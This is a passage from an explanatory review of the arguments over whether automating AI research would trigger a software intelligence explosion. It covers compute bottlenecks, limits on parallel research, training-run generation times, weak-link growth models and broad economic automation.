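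The dispute depends partly on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and that further research could plausibly improve these extrapolations. But small experiments may reveal little about what works as the largest models keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the main stage of training, has been 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Small experiments could therefore miss or understate some of the most valuable improvements. If the compute needed for small experiments falls only at the slower rate, δ would be about 0.44, close to the middle case above. This is a rough inference from one estimate, but it suggests that assuming either extreme would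 be unsafe.

Ho and Whitfill propose two studies to test this argument directly. The first would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. The second would check whether algorithms that succeed in small training runs also succeed in large ones. It could eventually require a training run of the largest size, which few organizations can afford.

### Thirteen years of unequal growth

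A reader commenting on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* raised a different objection. In the thirteen years after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labor at the frontier grew by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have been nearly useless at one end of that period.

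The function shows this when ρ is −0.4. If compute and researchers are in balance today, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1 percent. If they were in balance in 2012 instead, additional chips would be almost worthless now, yet companies keep buying them in enormous quantities. Both results are hard to believe. Davidson found the objection fairly compelling against the simple function, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2.

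Another commenter replied that chips had also become vastly cheaper relative to wages. Companies would have bought more chips per researcher even if the two were complements, so a measure of substitution has to compare the change in the ratio of chips to researchers with the change in their relative prices. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried this and found that compute and labor were substitutes under one model and complements under another. The point about prices weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. If compute and labor were complements, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, and the first commenter thinks they clearly haven't.

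The skeptical argument is stronger if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. Their number has not grown by eight orders of magnitude, and Davidson guesses that it has fallen slightly because training runs grew faster than total compute. He estimates that effective labor grew perhaps tenfold over the past decade, after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. With ρ at −0.4, that growth would reduce the effect of one percent more labor from 0.5 percent to about 0.28 percent. Labor would matter less than before but still be useful, which seems realistic. A scarcity of near-frontier experiments would also explain the spending, since companies would need ever more compute just to keep the number of these experiments steady.

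But if near-frontier experiments limit progress and have become scarcer, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and Davidson says it has not. A commenter questioned whether such experiments had become scarcer within each company. A company that now spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million could still put half of its training compute into 500 experiments at a thousandth of full scale. Davidson believes that OpenAI's largest runs in 2015 used far less than a tenth of its compute and that this is no longer true, but he is not confident. Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI in 2024 suggests a smaller change than he supposes, because all of the final runs together used 9.6 percent of its compute, and the largest run used less than that.

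### How much better researchers could do

The first commenter also asked readers to imagine a company with OpenAI's resources but a staff of aliens who think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. This company would probably progress much more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps ten times more slowly. By symmetry, a company whose staff thought ten times faster and were all excellent should progress perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI. It would be surprising if the benefits of better researchers stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff.

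With ρ at −0.4, the function isn't symmetrical in this way. Cutting labor to a tenth makes progress about four times slower, while increasing it tenfold makes progress only 2.4 times faster. Davidson defends the assumption that the inputs are now roughly balanced by pointing out that companies pay top researchers very high salaries and that those researchers keep asking for more compute. The balance may not be much of a coincidence, since a company that can buy both inputs has little reason to keep adding one that has stopped helping. Still, Davidson calls the alien company probably the strongest argument against the version based on near-frontier experiments.

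The low ceilings also conflict with what some AI researchers expect. In the AI Futures Project's survey, the median guess was that having only top researchers would give a sixfold speedup. That already exceeds a ceiling of 5.7, without any superhuman ability. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but anyone who accepts a ρ of −0.4 has to reject the median. Davidson himself finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases this on what unlimited labor could do, such as designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and optimizing every part of a company's software. But this is a judgment about the quantity in dispute, and he grants that a skeptic could simply accept a low ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right function, because it depends on how much intelligence helps research and on how AI systems differ from people.

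Davidson finally replies that the function treats every input as indispensable, while there may be several routes to better AI. Companies could improve the software that lets a model use tools, or have models produce data for their successors, and would choose whichever route made the best use of abundant labor. These routes need fewer large experiments, but they still need chips. A model that writes training data uses inference compute, and someone still has to test whether the data help. In principle, AI researchers could even replace an experiment by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson admits that this is impractical, and it would presumably use far more compute than the experiment, since the AI researchers run on chips.

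He is unsure how far his conclusion differs from Epoch's. His 10 to 40 percent chance of a software-only explosion refers to at least a hundred-thousandfold increase in effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year, with no new hardware. That would take almost 17 doublings of efficiency, compared with two or three a year at today's pace. A ceiling of 5.7 would make this impossible, while a ceiling of 32 would leave room for it if ideas did not become much harder to find along the way.

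## The argument that experiments take time and research cannot be divided without limit

With enough chips, a company could run a thousand experiments at once, but each one would still take as long as it does now. When one experiment depends on the result of another, the company has to wait, however many chips and researchers it has. So even if compute is plentiful, a skeptic can doubt that 20 million AI researchers would make progress thousands of times faster.

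Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics and one of Cunningham's co-authors, models this argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He starts from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. A manufacturer that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same things twice. But if two research teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

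The growth equation allows for some of this through λ, the exponent on research effort. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 68 percent faster. But the equation applies the same 68 percent to every doubling, whether from ten to twenty researchers or from ten million to twenty million, which implies that a large enough workforce could reach any speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a fixed λ of 0.75 to estimate how AI would affect technology across the whole economy. Applied to AI research, even this value implies that replacing 5,000 people with 20 million AI researchers would double algorithmic efficiency in under seven hours, which is absurd because a single training run takes months.

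That paper suggests fixing this by letting λ fall as the workforce grows, because researchers would divide up the most divisible tasks first. Trammell goes further and argues that at any moment there is a limit to how much research effort anyone can use. In his example, a robot factory could bring in any number of today's engineers and still not double its productivity within ten minutes, because the engineers have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Better technology can raise the limit, as an accurate simulator of the production line would by letting them test many changes at once, but someone has to develop that technology first.

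### The scarcer of two inputs

Trammell gives the name "parallelization technology" to anything that helps people or machines divide, coordinate and recombine research. The simulator is one example, and Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is another. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of two quantities:

E = min(R, P)

R stands for raw research inputs, and P for the amount of input that current parallelization technology can put to use. If a company has 20 million AI researchers but can use only 100,000 of them productively, the other 19.9 million add nothing until P rises. Trammell thinks R has usually been the scarcer quantity. Automation could reverse this by making R grow extremely fast.

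The outcome depends on how fast P grows, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard result holds and the loop can explode. If P grows faster than the technological frontier advances but more slowly than the number of researchers, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

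The growth equation can illustrate these cases, although this is a simplification and not Trammell's own formulation. As before, R grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A. Let P grow in proportion to A^γ, where γ (gamma) measures how much each gain in efficiency improves parallelization technology. Once P is the scarcer quantity, progress accelerates only if

λ × γ > β

or equivalently if γ is greater than 1/r. The table uses the invented values of 0.8 for λ and 0.5 for β, which make r equal to 1.6.

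| γ | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 81% | Acceleration, as in the standard model |
| 0.8 | 91% | Slower acceleration |
| 0.625 | 100% | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 107% | Progress slows down |

If the first doubling takes a year, an unlimited number of doublings takes almost eleven years when γ is 0.8, compared with just over five in the standard model. For Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, γ would have to exceed a threshold between 0.53 and 0.83.

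An r above 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion but no longer enough. Trammell draws the same conclusion from his own model and says researchers have barely studied the missing parameter.

### Why research resists division

Even a company with a vast number of chips could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better once they know how earlier attempts turned out.

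Trammell identifies two obstacles to dividing this work. One is that experiments have serial depth, meaning some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Training, for example, adjusts a model in many small steps, and each step starts from the model the previous step produced. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes a chain of dependent steps finish sooner.

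The other obstacle is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results, spread out across the promising directions and combine their findings. Only a limited number can work together productively at any given time, and raising that number is itself a research problem with the same obstacles.

He concedes that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with identical knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects that replacing human researchers with machines could cause a large one-time jump in P. If P jumped high enough, the limit might not matter until the workforce had grown far beyond its initial size, and much progress could happen before then.

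Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says today's are much less varied.

His model also covers only one way that automation speeds up research, by increasing the number of researchers. AI systems could become better researchers too, and one with better judgment might need three rounds of experiments where others need ten, which would shorten the chain of dependent experiments. Trammell accepts this, and he still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. He objects to the usual evidence for one, and above all to forecasts of when it would come.

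### A new model every three months

The most obvious serial step in AI research is the training run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation of models takes nine months of research followed by three months of training. If research becomes s times faster and training does not, the time per generation in months is

T = 9/s + 3

Making research ten times faster shortens a model generation from 12 months to 3.9, so new models arrive only about three times as often. At a hundred times the speed, a generation still takes about 3.1 months, and no increase in research speed can bring it below three months.

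The example makes training look like a severe limit because it assumes that research stops while a model trains. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the two overlap. During a three-month training run, researchers working ten times faster would do as much research as they do in thirty months at today's pace, and the next model could include all of it. A fixed training time limits the number of model generations per year, but not how much better each one is. It also delays feedback, because a new model can't help with research until its training is finished.

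The three-month figure is also uncertain. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, gave it as the length of a leading run in March 2025, but later runs may be longer. Epoch AI estimated from 38 large language models released after 2020 that frontier runs were getting 1.4 times longer each year. It expected run lengths to stop growing at about nine months, around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Extending that trend back from May 2027 would put frontier runs at about seven months in late 2026, and a generation could then be no shorter than that.

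Epoch AI's limit of nine months comes from the cost of starting too early. A run that has to finish by a certain date can do more calculation if it starts sooner, but it then has to use older chips and algorithms. If technology improves at a continuous yearly rate g, a run of L years achieves an amount proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L is 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of chips 1.35-fold. These make g about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own central figure.

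The same calculation also supports a reply to the skeptics. If algorithms improved ten times faster, g would be about 11.3 and the best length would fall to roughly one month. A company would have a strong reason to shorten its runs, because a model trained for nine months would be badly out of date by the end. A one-month run would do only an eighth as much raw computation on the same chips, but a little over two months of algorithmic progress at that pace would make up the difference.

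### The time between rounds

Ord treats this delay as the most neglected part of the problem. He calls the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop its generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations and nuclear chain reactions. The growth equation leaves this time out because it assumes that every improvement feeds back instantly. When a microphone is 30 meters from its loudspeaker, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. A continuous curve describes such short steps well enough, but a step in AI research can last months.

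A simple example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a system's ability, A, starts at 1 and grows by the square of its current value, A², in each three-month generation. If the growth is continuous, A becomes infinite after three months. If it happens in separate steps, one per generation, A rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 at the end of a year. This is still faster than any exponential, but A never becomes infinite.

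Ord proves that ability growing in discrete generations can become infinite at a finite date only if it both grows without bound and has generation times that shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total time has no limit. Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time, and any minimum, however short, would prevent ability from becoming infinite at a finite date.

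This result matters less for safety than it might seem to, because a process that never becomes infinite can be more worrying over the next few years than one that does. Ord compares two processes. In one, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, it takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second ever becomes infinite, and it takes about a century to do so. But if both start with A at 1, then after four generations, or a little over two years, the first has reached a number with 620 digits while the second has roughly tripled.

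Ord also acknowledges that a steady tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers, without changing the shape of the curve. The outcome he finds plausible is somewhere in between, with progress accelerating as AI takes over research and generation times fall. Once they can fall no further, progress continues at a fast but steady exponential rate until it approaches some ceiling on ability, provided each generation still improves on the last by the same percentage. In the invented example, if each generation doubled efficiency, doing research ten times faster would raise the yearly gain from twofold to about eightfold, and no research speedup could raise it above sixteenfold. This outcome is close to Trammell's third case, although Ord reaches it through generation times rather than the number of researchers.

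It would also be hard to tell from early data which course AI was on. Ord shows that if monthly growth went from 10 percent to 20 to 30 and kept rising in that pattern forever, the level reached would still be finite at every date, even though the early months might look like the start of infinite growth. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

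### Ways around a long run

Davidson answers the training objection by arguing that a company can use part of its software progress to shorten training. He estimates, very roughly, that AI software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the company uses to train an equally capable model with half the compute and in half the time, so the whole cycle runs twice as fast. Acceleration therefore takes about 20 percent longer than without retraining. In an extreme scenario where one doubling of software is enough to double the pace, retraining raises the number to two, so it slows the fastest explosions most.

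His simulation gives a larger delay. It begins just after a company automates its research, with algorithms doubling in efficiency every month. With one set of values, abilities become infinite after 5 months if improvements take effect immediately. If the company has to retrain, this takes about 16 months when its first run lasted 100 days and 10 months when it lasted 30 days. Davidson attributes the gap between 20 percent and threefold to timing. The smaller estimate assumes that automation arrives gradually and companies shorten their runs along the way, while the simulation has it arrive suddenly when runs are still long, so training time delays progress more.

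Both estimates depend on companies being able to parallelize training well enough to turn saved compute into saved time, a condition Davidson mentions only briefly. If they can't, he writes, retraining could slow an explosion much more. Serial depth matters here because halving the number of training steps shortens the run directly, while an improvement that reduces the compute per step may free half the chips but leave the run almost as long.

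A company could also keep improving the same model through better tools or further training. An AI system can redesign the software around it, such as its prompts and tools, in seconds. But Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same, because that software is a tiny part of what makes a system good at research. Further training changes the model and so could bring larger gains, but it takes longer.

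Faster chips would reduce the time that every chain of calculations takes. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI systems take over the work of doubling computer speed. The first doubling takes two years, and each one doubles the AI systems' own speed, so the next takes one year, then half a year, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. In reality, new chips can't be used until factories produce them, and Ord says it takes decades to design a successor to the current method of printing the most advanced chips. Faster chips would therefore help with serial depth, but they can't help an intelligence explosion that has to run on existing hardware.

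### Growing teams of agents

Trammell's claim about coordination can be tested fairly directly. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined research problem, such as making NanoGPT, a program for training small language models, train more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what size additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

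The fixed period helps separate two reasons that progress can slow over many years. Extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, or the remaining ideas may be harder to find, and historical data mix these effects. Groups that start from the same program and stop at the same time face nearly the same supply of ideas, so any difference in their results is better evidence of the effect of group size. The experimenters would also have to give every agent its own compute, because large groups might otherwise do badly only because they were short of chips.

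Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* adds a less resource-intensive study of past improvements to NanoGPT. If each improvement works about as well without the others, many agents could have found them at the same time. If later improvements help only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order.

Existing work bears on the question only indirectly. *Adaptive parallel reasoning* (Xie and Lian, 2026) surveys models that decide for themselves when to split a problem into independent parts, how many parts to work on at once and how to coordinate them. This is parallelization technology in Trammell's sense, and it is improving, but splitting up one problem is much easier than running a research program. Chan and colleagues report that the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack coordinated through a makeshift message board, so large groups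 of agents can evidently organize themselves to some extent without tools built for the purpose. But nobody set 100 agents the same task for comparison, so it is unclear how much the other 1,100 added.

Even a successful NanoGPT test would address only part of the argument. Small models train quickly, so the agents could go through many rounds of trial and error in the time available. The results would show how many agents can work together when feedback is fast, but they would be much weaker evidence of how the agents would fare when each experiment takes three months.

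## The growth economists' argument from weak links and harder ideas

Economists who doubt an intelligence explosion rely more on two older arguments than on Trammell's limit on parallel research, a recent addition to growth theory. One is that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes more and more research. The other is that weak links, the slow but necessary tasks in a process, hold back the whole process however fast the other tasks become.

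### Chips and crops

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. They defined research productivity as the technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, which they calculated by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 7 percent a year. For the yields of major American crops, such as corn and wheat, it fell by about 5 percent a year.

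Cunningham and colleagues conclude that stable growth in such industries requires ever more research effort. Whether a fully automated loop would supply enough depends on r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort. r can't be determined from falling research productivity alone. Over about four decades, chip density doubled roughly twenty times while research effort doubled a little more than four times, so r was about 5. Crop yields grew by only about 1.5 percent a year while research effort grew by about 5 percent, so r was about 0.3.

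Research productivity fell faster in chips than in crops, yet by these rough calculations chips are far above the threshold of 1 and crops are far below it. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for AI software, 1.2 to 1.9, lie in between. So the fact that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't rule out acceleration.

### The cost of a slow task

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea of weak links to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They started from the economist William Baumol's observation that when one activity becomes much more productive, it becomes cheap, and the activities that have not improved take up a growing share of total cost. Further gains in the cheap activity then add little. If research tasks are complements, the pace of progress eventually depends on the necessary tasks that are hardest to improve. Charles Jones argues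 in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links could delay the economic effects of even very capable AI.

The arithmetic is simplest when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Suppose that AI becomes x times more productive at tasks that make up a share s of total cost, while the inputs to all other tasks stay the same. Output is then multiplied by

Y = 1 / (s/x + 1 − s)

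As x grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − s). If the tasks account for 2 percent of cost, unlimited productivity multiplies output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2 percent. If AI has unlimited productivity at tasks that account for 60 percent of research cost, it multiplies output by 1/0.4, or 2.5. AI that is only ten times more productive at those tasks achieves most of that gain, raising output 2.2-fold. The tasks' share of cost has then fallen from 60 to 13 percent, so improving them by another one percent adds only 0.13 percent to output.

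This calculation leaves out the fact that a laboratory that no longer has to pay for some tasks can spend the savings on the rest. Benjamin Jones (2025) accounts for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. If 60 percent of the budget becomes available, the remaining tasks can receive 2.5 times as much money, which multiplies the original gain by 2.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, moving the budget always squares the gain.

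| Share of research cost that AI makes free | Gain with other inputs unchanged | Gain if savings go to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

The larger gains assume that the laboratory can buy more of whatever is scarce at today's prices. An AI company might not be able to do that quickly if the scarce input were chips or people with exceptional judgment. With Ho and Whitfill's one-third share for labor, making all labor free would let progress go 1.5 times as fast with the existing chips, and 2.25 times as fast if the company could spend the saved wages on more chips.

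At the bottom of the table, the speedup is enormous even with strong weak links. Benjamin Jones therefore thinks it matters more how many tasks AI can do than how well it does them. In one of his examples, machines already do half of all research tasks and account for a third of the cost. To make progress ten times faster, AI has to take over about half of what people still do, no matter how capable it is. The same speedup requires machines to become about 100 times more productive on average if AI takes over 60 percent, and about 10 times if it takes over 80 percent. If AI takes over 90 percent and machine productivity is unlimited, progress could be 225 times faster.

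All of these are immediate gains, and Benjamin Jones expects them to shrink as ideas get harder to find.

### Evidence for strong weak links

Benjamin Jones supports the elasticity of 0.5 by citing his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how people's contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. These contributions were complements in every field, and the median estimate corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5. But the study looked at people working with other people, and an AI system that takes over most of a project may not combine with human contributions in the same way.

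Benjamin Jones also points to past tools. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, greatly improved an important part of drug design without making the whole process much faster. These examples are good evidence that weak links limit what narrow tools can do, but weaker evidence about AI that can do most tasks in a field. Jones himself thinks such AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research is partly software design, but it also needs experiments, and he expects much smaller gains in fields where experiments are a large part of the work.

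### A human share that keeps shrinking

The weak-link table treats the share of automated tasks as fixed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the AI governance research organization GovAI, lets that share grow as AI improves. Tadepalli objects to the usual growth equation because it implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, and instead divides research into complementary tasks, some of which AI can't yet do at all.

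AI improves in two ways in his model. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks for each unit of inference compute. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips both stay fixed. If h is the share of tasks that only people can do and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then even unlimited AI labor cannot raise research effort above

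L / h^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the effort the human researchers could supply alone. With σ at 0.5, this is L/h². When people still do 40 percent of tasks, the ceiling is 6.25 times the effort of the human staff. This matches the table's figure for a 60 percent share because in both cases the freed resources, here the researchers themselves, move to the remaining tasks.

If AI then learns to do half of the remaining human tasks, h falls to 20 percent and the ceiling rises to 25 times the human effort. Halving h again raises the ceiling to 100 times. So weak links stop an acceleration in this model only if the human share shrinks too slowly.

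An explosion needs capability and efficiency to improve fast enough at the same time. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI labor becomes abundant on the tasks it can do, but human labor still limits the rest. If only capability improves quickly, a fixed amount of AI labor has to cover more and more tasks. For example, if a company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers, the company gains flexibility when AI learns more tasks, but it doesn't gain any more AI labor.

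Tadepalli measures each kind of improvement in doublings, as with r. Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labor doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. Progress accelerates without limit only if both numbers are above 1, and the smaller one determines how strongly it accelerates. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling doubles whenever the human share falls by 29 percent, for example from 40 percent to about 28 percent.

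In this model, growth can explode even though people always keep some share of the tasks. Tadepalli reads Aghion, Jones and Jones as saying that explosive growth requires full automation. His result is that explosive growth depends instead on how fast tasks are automated, so full automation would not be a threshold.

### Two estimates and 200,000 draws

Tadepalli then asks whether recent progress has been fast enough. He estimates that the work AI does per unit of compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. These estimates put efficiency returns at 1.07, barely above the threshold.

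Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly. He uses METR's measure of a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software. He infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. These estimates give capability returns of 3.45. Each doubling of research effort cuts the human share by a factor of about 2.5, and a factor of 1.3 would be enough at his preferred elasticity of 0.61.

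The central estimates satisfy both conditions, but the uncertainty is wide. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges he considers consistent with the evidence, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, and in 7 percent the reverse happened. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. The draws are stronger evidence that the efficiency condition is harder to meet, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of them.

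This result is surprising for the weak-link argument, because the human tasks are usually not what stops the explosion. But the estimate of capability rests on the strong assumption that a task's difficulty for AI depends only on how long it takes a person, so that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. An AI system might finish a programming task that takes a person a week and still be poor at a ten-minute judgment about which project to drop. If such judgments are necessary, the human share could shrink much more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

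Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress also differ by a factor of ten. Learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than learning all the other inputs together would. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of the model, although he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His result therefore bears only on whether human labor would hold back an explosion, not on whether a shortage of experiments would.

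### Research fields that feed each other

A software loop too weak to accelerate on its own could still do so as part of a larger system. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI helps with research in many sectors, including software and chips. Better software improves the AI systems that design chips, and better chips run more AI systems that work on software. Higher output also pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive, in the strict sense of going to infinity in finite time, when these loops together overcome diminishing returns.

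A simplified version with two sectors shows how this can happen. Suppose AI does a share f of research tasks in both software and chips, the elasticity between tasks is 1, and better chips go into use at once. Progress then accelerates if

f × (r for software + r for chips) > 1

If r is 0.7 for both software and chips, neither loop can sustain acceleration alone, even with full automation, but the two add up to 1.4. The high returns in chip research also make a large difference. If r is 1.5 for software and 5 for chips, automating only 13 percent of tasks gives 0.13 × 6.5, or about 0.85.

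In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report results from their full model, which includes the rest of the economy. In this model, growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 percent of tasks in every sector, and 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in the production of final goods. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

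These numbers are low largely because the calculation assumes an elasticity of 1, which removes weak links. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider weak links important to the economics of AI. They cite a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which each further increase in the number of AI workers is less useful, so growth caused by AI trails off. They argue that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this effect, which agrees with Tadepalli's result. But neither the 13 percent threshold nor the six-year simulation includes weak links, so both are better read as showing how strong linked loops can be than as forecasts. An explosion could also take many decades if the loops are only just above the threshold.

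In a review of the field, Trammell and Korinek conclude more cautiously that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself.

### Growth at the speed of compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from a more extreme assumption, that AI can eventually do all economically valuable work, but reaches a calmer conclusion. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale University and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth needs in order to continue, from supplementary work, which people value but growth doesn't depend on. In his model, AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, including science, so no human weak link remains.

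Growth still doesn't explode. If compute grows at a rate g and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, technology eventually grows at the rate g/β and output at

g × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grew 20 percent a year and β were 2, technology would grow 10 percent a year and output 30 percent. Both rates would stay constant, and Restrepo concludes that an explosion would require an exploding amount of compute.

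Restrepo's assumptions rule out the feedbacks that other economists study. He assumes that compute grows at a steady rate, unaffected by research or output, and that the compute AI needs for each kind of work settles at a fixed level, so research eventually stops reducing it. His model shows that automating every task, including science, doesn't guarantee an explosion without these feedbacks, but it isn't evidence that they are weak. Growth could also be extremely fast without an explosion. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, which means it has more than tripled each year. If that continued, which is unlikely, output in Restrepo's model would eventually grow even faster.

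### Where the models part

| Model | Do slow tasks hold back the rest? | Tasks left to people | Does progress add to AI labor? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Jones | Yes | A fixed share | No | A one-time speedup |
| Tadepalli | Yes | A share that keeps shrinking | Yes, through efficiency | Explosion if both returns exceed 1 |
| Davidson and colleagues, 13 percent case | No | A fixed share | Yes, through software, chips and investment | Explosion |
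| Restrepo | Yes | No bottleneck work, in the long run | No | Steady exponential growth |

Research could speed up enormously even if humans still did some of the tasks. Suppose AI took over 95 percent of AI research tasks and automation went no further. With σ at 0.5, research effort could reach 400 times what the human staff could supply alone, if AI labor were abundant and compute for experiments didn't run short. With λ at 0.5, progress would be 20 times faster at first, then slow as ideas became harder to find. A skeptic who thinks weak links will prevent even a temporary surge has to argue that automation will stall well short of 95 percent.

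It could stall because new tools create new work for people. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, where computers made important calculations vastly faster but people still do a large share of the important tasks. If AI research develops in the same way, AI systems could take over most of today's tasks while researchers work on new ones. Tadepalli's calculation omits this possibility because it infers the human share from a fixed set of test tasks.

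## The argument that automating the whole economy matters more than automating research

Even if AI removed every weak link in research, research would still be a small part of the economy. In Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, where they also argue that compute for experiments limits AI research, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will therefore create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work, such as the jobs of shop staff, estate agents and IT workers. They accept that AI that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth, but they think the same AI would add much more if companies also used it for all other work.

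### A fifth of past growth

Labor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credits privately funded research with about 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, which gets much less money but probably brings larger benefits to the rest of the economy. The total of 0.4 points is roughly 20 percent of productivity growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, an increase in equipment per worker. Much of the rest came from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

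American firms and households invest about $5 trillion a year in capital and about $1 trillion in private research. They spend far more on labor, and about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor. One percent more labor raises output by about 0.6 percent, which Erdil and Barnett put at roughly five times the effect of one percent more research. They conclude that AI would add most to growth by automating the work on which the most money is spent. The larger economy could then invest in more capital, and they expect growth to accelerate, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more.

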